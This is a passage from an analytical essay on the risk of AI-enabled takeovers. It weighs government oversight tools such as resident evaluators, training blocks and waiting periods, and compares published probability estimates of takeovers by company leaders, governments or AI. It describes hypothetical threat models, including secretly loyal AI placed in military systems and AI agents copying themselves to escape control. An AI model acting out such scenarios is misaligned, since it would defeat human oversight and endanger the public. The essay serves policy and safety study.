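The resident evaluators would probably add the most. Banks already have to let examiners look at their books all year, and an examiner who knows what a normal month looks like is more likely to notice unusual activity. An evaluator at an AI company could ask why a few people had started using a version of the model that nobody had tested. The government could then base a decision to block training on evidence that did not come from the chief executive. But blocking training would not stop a company from plotting with a model it had already trained.

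Anthropic had circulated a weaker proposal only weeks earlier. Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, on 28 September, according to Görgen. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under consideration. Under Anthropic's bill, the organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

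The court requirement has some merit because it would keep officials from blocking a model just because its maker had annoyed them, and American courts can issue a temporary order within a day when the evidence is strong enough. But it would be hard to show that a covert takeover is "imminent", because the danger may look remote until very late and most of the proof is on the company's own computers. A government with its own evaluators inside the company could perhaps meet this standard, but one that relied on the company's summaries probably could not.

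Under a mandatory waiting period, a company could not use a new model for research until a set time had passed. Officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous to delay its use. The rule is crude and delays safe models as much as dangerous ones, but it does not depend on anyone noticing the danger on the first day.

Overriding state laws could remove one way for the public to learn about AI incidents. Federal officials might have learned about OpenAI's 80 incidents anyway, but a state attorney general put the number in a public complaint. California used general business and nuisance laws, so a carefully written federal bill could override the states' AI rules and still allow lawsuits like this one. If the bill were vague, companies could argue that it blocked these lawsuits too.

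David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, often through rules that keep out competitors. The charge is reasonable in principle, because outside tests and risk assessments take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a big one's. A waiting period that applied to everyone would also tend to keep the leader ahead, because a rival three months behind would have to wait just as long.

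It seems wrong, though, to describe the whole plan as an attempt to gain protection from competitors. A company that wanted only that would be unlikely to invite government evaluators into its offices or let officials block its training runs, and Anthropic would be among the first companies subject to both. Thresholds such as SB 53's $500 million in revenue can also spare small companies most of the cost of complying.

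The charge fits some of the industry's other projects better. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. According to Görgen, Altman told employees that the companies would have to create it without the government. One of its jobs would be to decide how companies report incidents, and the Hugging Face attack showed how important the definition of an incident is. If Congress copied the Authority's rules into law, the three companies would have defined which incidents they must report.

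### When the government is the danger

Whoever holds the powers in these proposals might abuse them. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally, for example, would find a frontier developer extremely useful. Stix and colleagues note that developers might merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and that most of their concerns about internal deployment would still apply. Officials would then be among the people with exclusive access.

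Early access to a model 30 days before anyone outside the company except its testers would give officials a month's lead over Congress, the courts, the press and the opposition. At today's pace of AI progress, that lead is useful for repairing government networks but of little use to someone plotting a takeover. It would be far more useful if AI research sped up, and the 90 days in the May draft would have been more useful still. The test that decides which models qualify is classified, so outsiders would struggle to know which models the government had.

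The power to block training could also create a dangerous lead. Suppose that two companies are three months apart and the government stops the second for another three months, on safety grounds that nobody else can check. The first company is now six months ahead and owes its position to the people in office. Officials could also widen a lead by withdrawing a rival's products, which would cut off the money it needs for chips. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, only months after the Defense Department had declared the company a supply chain risk. The timing does not show that the June action was a punishment, but companies and the public need published rules to tell a safety decision from a political one.

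The reporting laws are weakest for government and military work. California and New York both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exceptions have ordinary reasons, since a state cannot regulate the US military and armies have real secrets. But a president and a developer's chief executive working together could put their most sensitive project under a federal contract, and outside regulators would have much less right to ask about it.

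Preventing both kinds of takeover is difficult because a government needs different abilities for each. If AI agents had taken over a company and were copying themselves elsewhere, the state might need to act within hours, and a long argument between agencies could make it too late to stop them. But if the president was part of the plot, the country would need other people who could refuse to cooperate and knew enough to realize they should.

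Sharing information more widely than power would help with both. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services can already send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. New York's new office can share incident reports and summaries of internal risks with other public bodies. A company and a president would then have to deceive officials in several states and Brussels, as well as Washington. At present, however, those officials would mostly receive the company's own account, and sharing a false account more widely would not protect anyone. The officials would be a much better check if some could send their own evaluators, though each evaluator would add to the risk of leaks.

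The power to stop a model is also less dangerous than the power to use it. An official who could only halt a training run, for a few days unless a court extended the order, could do a company a lot of damage but would not gain the superhuman adviser and army of hackers that would come from taking over its chips and directing its models. In the OpenBrain story, the president's national AI project puts the chief executive's AI in every data centre. Emergency laws could let officials switch a system off quickly but require the agreement of Congress or a court before anyone in government could run it.

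## How likely is it, according to those who have made estimates?

Estimates from several people who study this danger range from 2% to about one in three. These are probabilities of different events, so the people who made them may disagree less than it appears.

### Estimates for takeovers led by people

Stefan Torges gives the most detailed estimate, with a probability for each of several routes by which a small group could take power. He puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Only about 8 of those percentage points come from routes involving just the leader of an AI company, mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

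Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives by the end of the century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Torges counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. That includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back. He leaves out cases where power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it. He counts alliances between a company and a head of government separately, so the 8% excludes one of the two routes he considers most likely.

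Torges gave each route a probability range, based partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple model whose inputs were also gut feelings. He then added up the midpoints. The ranges are wide, such as 2% to 10% for an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. He thinks the total could reasonably be a few points lower, or about 25% if he included some less likely routes.

Torges's figures are for gaining control of the future, which is harder than gaining control of one country. He puts the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage at about 70%, and uses this as an input for nearly every route. If this works as a simple multiplier, his estimates imply about an 11% chance that a company leader takes over a country. That figure assumes developers solve alignment in time. If they had only an even chance of doing so, it would fall to less than 6%.

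Members of AI Futures Project gave estimates ranging from 2% to 20% for the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, provided that AI does not take over first. AI Futures Project says the probability is higher if small groups are counted as well as lone chief executives. It also thinks that a sufficiently concerned government should be able to prevent such a takeover, and would find this considerably easier than preventing misalignment. Any estimate therefore depends largely on a guess about whether governments will become concerned in time.

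In an interview, AXRP's *46* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his figure for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the estimate is 10% over the next 30 years.

Davidson thinks several of the steps towards a coup are fairly likely. He expects that only a few companies will build superintelligence, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that these executives will probably use AI to gain somewhat more influence. He is more doubtful about two later steps. First, a company leader would have to be willing to do something as extreme as making AI secretly loyal to them, before the world had put checks in place. Second, the plan would have to work, which means getting the secretly loyal AI into military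 systems and being confident that it was not misaligned.

Davidson suggested 40% for each of these two steps, which gives 16%. The earlier steps would need a combined chance of about 60% to bring the total down to his original answer of 10%. While explaining this, he remarked that a coup could come through either a company or the head of state, and that perhaps he should add the two chances together. If each were 10%, the total would be nearly twice his original answer.

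Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing of the OpenBrain story, is much more sceptical about company plots. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, "I can't make it hang together." The chief executive would have to conspire with members of the alignment team and with security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital chief executive getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Alexander finds a government takeover more frightening, but thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent one.

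The hospital comparison works well for a company whose staff do most of the work, but less well for one like OpenBrain, where AI does nearly all the research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether enough people will still understand how the company trains its AI by the time a plot becomes technically possible.

Alexander gives no probability for a corporate coup. If the first AIs able to eliminate humanity do not do so, he gives a 30% chance that humanity still permanently loses much of its potential. That estimate covers partly misaligned AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as regimes with abhorrent values. It would leave out many successful coups, because he expects most of them to turn out fine. He argues that in a world of abundance, a completely secure dictator would have no reason to be brutal except sadism.

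### Estimates for takeovers led by AI

Christiano's estimates cover a much shorter period. In his November interview with Patel, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. The introduction to the interview describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. The figure is the probability that such a system will exist. People might still control it, or it might never try to seize power.

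When Patel asked about the chance of an AI takeover, Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. He thought the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence to arrive in that time, a 10% chance of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence, once built, has about a 30% chance of taking over. This is a rough estimate, because only the one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown.

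People often quote estimates of the chance of human extinction in debates about AI takeover, although a takeover need not kill anyone. Even one person's estimates can vary a great deal. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two statements by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. In one, he called 10% a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he put the risk of "the existential threat" above 50%. He may have meant different events or different periods.

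Surveys have a similar problem. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. It asked other researchers for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording evidently had a large effect. Neither question was about a takeover by one developer.

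### Why an average would mean nothing

| Estimate | Probability of what? | Assumptions and period | Why it is not the chance of a rapid, covert takeover by a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torges: 23% | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | Most of it involves heads of government |
| Torges: 8% | The same, through a company leader only | The same | Includes slow and open takeovers, and excludes takeovers of a single country |
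| AI Futures Project: 2% to 20% | A chief executive becomes dictator | No AI takeover, no stated deadline | Includes slow and open takeovers |
| Davidson, in AXRP: 10% | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | No stated deadline (30 years in his other interview) | Includes coups by a president |
| Christiano, to Patel: one in three | Superintelligence exists | Within a year, no slowdown | It is a capability, and nobody need use it to take over |
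| Christiano, to Patel: about 10% | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | Within a year | Includes takeovers that everybody can see, and excludes those led by people |
| Astral Codex Ten: 30% | Humanity permanently loses much of its potential | The first AIs able to eliminate humanity do not do so | Includes nuclear war and pandemics |

The average of these seven figures is about 18%, using 11% as the middle of AI Futures Project's range, but this average is not the probability of any event. It mixes a one-year period with a century, and worlds where alignment succeeds with worlds where it fails. It also counts some takeovers twice, since a company leader who gained control of humanity's future would be included in both of Torges's figures.

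None of the estimates requires a takeover to be both rapid and covert. Adapting Torges's 8% would require judging what share of the takeovers by company leaders in his estimate would happen within months and without outsiders understanding in time. If half would, the 8% would fall to 4%, and if alignment also had a 50% chance of being solved, it would fall to 2%. The adapted estimate would then have to add takeovers of a single country and takeovers led by AI.

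### Multiplying the conditions

Another approach is to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply them. Suppose AI progress has already become very fast, leaving four other conditions for a rapid, covert takeover: a large lead, secrecy, a way to turn the lead into power, and no effective response. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. At 60% each, it is about 13%.

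In these illustrations, doubling the chance of each of the four conditions makes the combined probability 16 times as large. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step could therefore reach very different conclusions about whether the danger deserves attention.

The conditions are also unlikely to be independent, since faster progress makes several of them easier to meet. Suppose AI research is equally likely to accelerate abruptly or gradually, and that each of the four conditions is 25 percentage points more likely than its average in the abrupt case and 25 points less likely in the gradual one. The average chance of each condition stays the same, but the chance that all four hold is considerably higher than if they were independent.

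| Average chance of each condition | All four hold, if independent | All four hold, if they depend on how abrupt the acceleration is | All four hold, if they always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 30% |
| 45% | 4.1% | 12% | 45% |
| 60% | 13% | 27% | 60% |

In the first row, nearly all of the 4.6% comes from the abrupt case, where each condition has a 55% chance. Someone who thinks about a typical future will therefore tend to underestimate the risk, since most of it comes from futures that are unusually bad in several ways at once. Correlation can also lower the result. If a company could get far ahead only by doing something that always alarmed its government, the chance of all four conditions being met would be zero, however likely each was by itself.

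People who multiply a long list of probabilities often forget to estimate each one as if the earlier steps had already happened. The chance that a government fails to stop a company might be 30% in general but 80% if the company has already hidden its lead. Multiplying four steps at 30% each gives 0.8%, but changing the last step to 80% raises the result to 2.2%.

The number of steps can also distort the estimate. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten steps at 80% each give 11%. If the ten are the same five steps split in half, each should get about 89% to keep the total at 33%, but people are reluctant to assign such high probabilities to every step, so their estimate comes out too low. A detailed story can just as easily make an estimate too high, because each detail about OpenBrain's chief executive makes his takeover easier to imagine while making that exact sequence of events less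 likely.

Safeguards can be more effective when they are independent of one another. Davidson suggests that armed forces could let one company's AI control a robot and let another company's AI shut the robot down. If each AI had a 10% chance of secretly serving a plotter, and those chances were independent, there would be a 1% chance that both were compromised. That figure could be much closer to 10% if the same plotter had influence at both companies, or if one company's AI had helped to train the other's.

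### Are the numbers worth having?

Nobody can check these estimates against past results, as people do with weather forecasts. If a forecaster's estimates are good, it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. No AI company has ever taken over a country, so there is no such record for takeovers and no obvious set of similar events to count. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, partly for this reason. A precise figure such as 23% can also make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

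The people who make the estimates concede much of this. Davidson calls his "very made up", and Torges admits that even his model relies on gut estimates. Alexander writes that he probably doesn't understand alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws, and that most of the smartest alignment researchers are much more pessimistic than he is.

Torges defends his probabilities only as one input for deciding what to work on, along with how bad each outcome would be, how much progress is possible and how many people are already working on it. He also lists the questions that would most change his estimates. For deciding what to work on, the comparisons between routes matter more than the total and are probably more reliable. For example, if Torges is too confident that superintelligence will arrive this century, that does not affect his judgment that heads of government are more dangerous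 than company leaders.

It would be hard to learn much even by waiting to see what happens. Christiano's one-in-three forecast for superintelligence can be checked in November 2027 if development does not slow down before then. A sceptic might instead have forecast 5%. If superintelligence has arrived by then, Christiano will have given that outcome nearly seven times the probability the sceptic did. If it has not, the sceptic will have given that outcome only about 1.4 times the probability Christiano did, which is weak evidence that Christiano was wrong.

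A forecast of a takeover is even harder to judge because people may act on it. If governments respond to these estimates by putting evaluators inside the companies and no takeover follows, the evaluators may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger.

Estimates with explicit assumptions are still more useful than calling a takeover "possible" or "unlikely", because readers can change the assumptions they disagree with. A reader who puts a country's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 35%, instead of Torges's 70%, can roughly halve his 8% estimate for company leaders. Someone who shares Alexander's doubts about corporate conspiracies can cut that estimate much further and leave the figures for heads of government almost unchanged.
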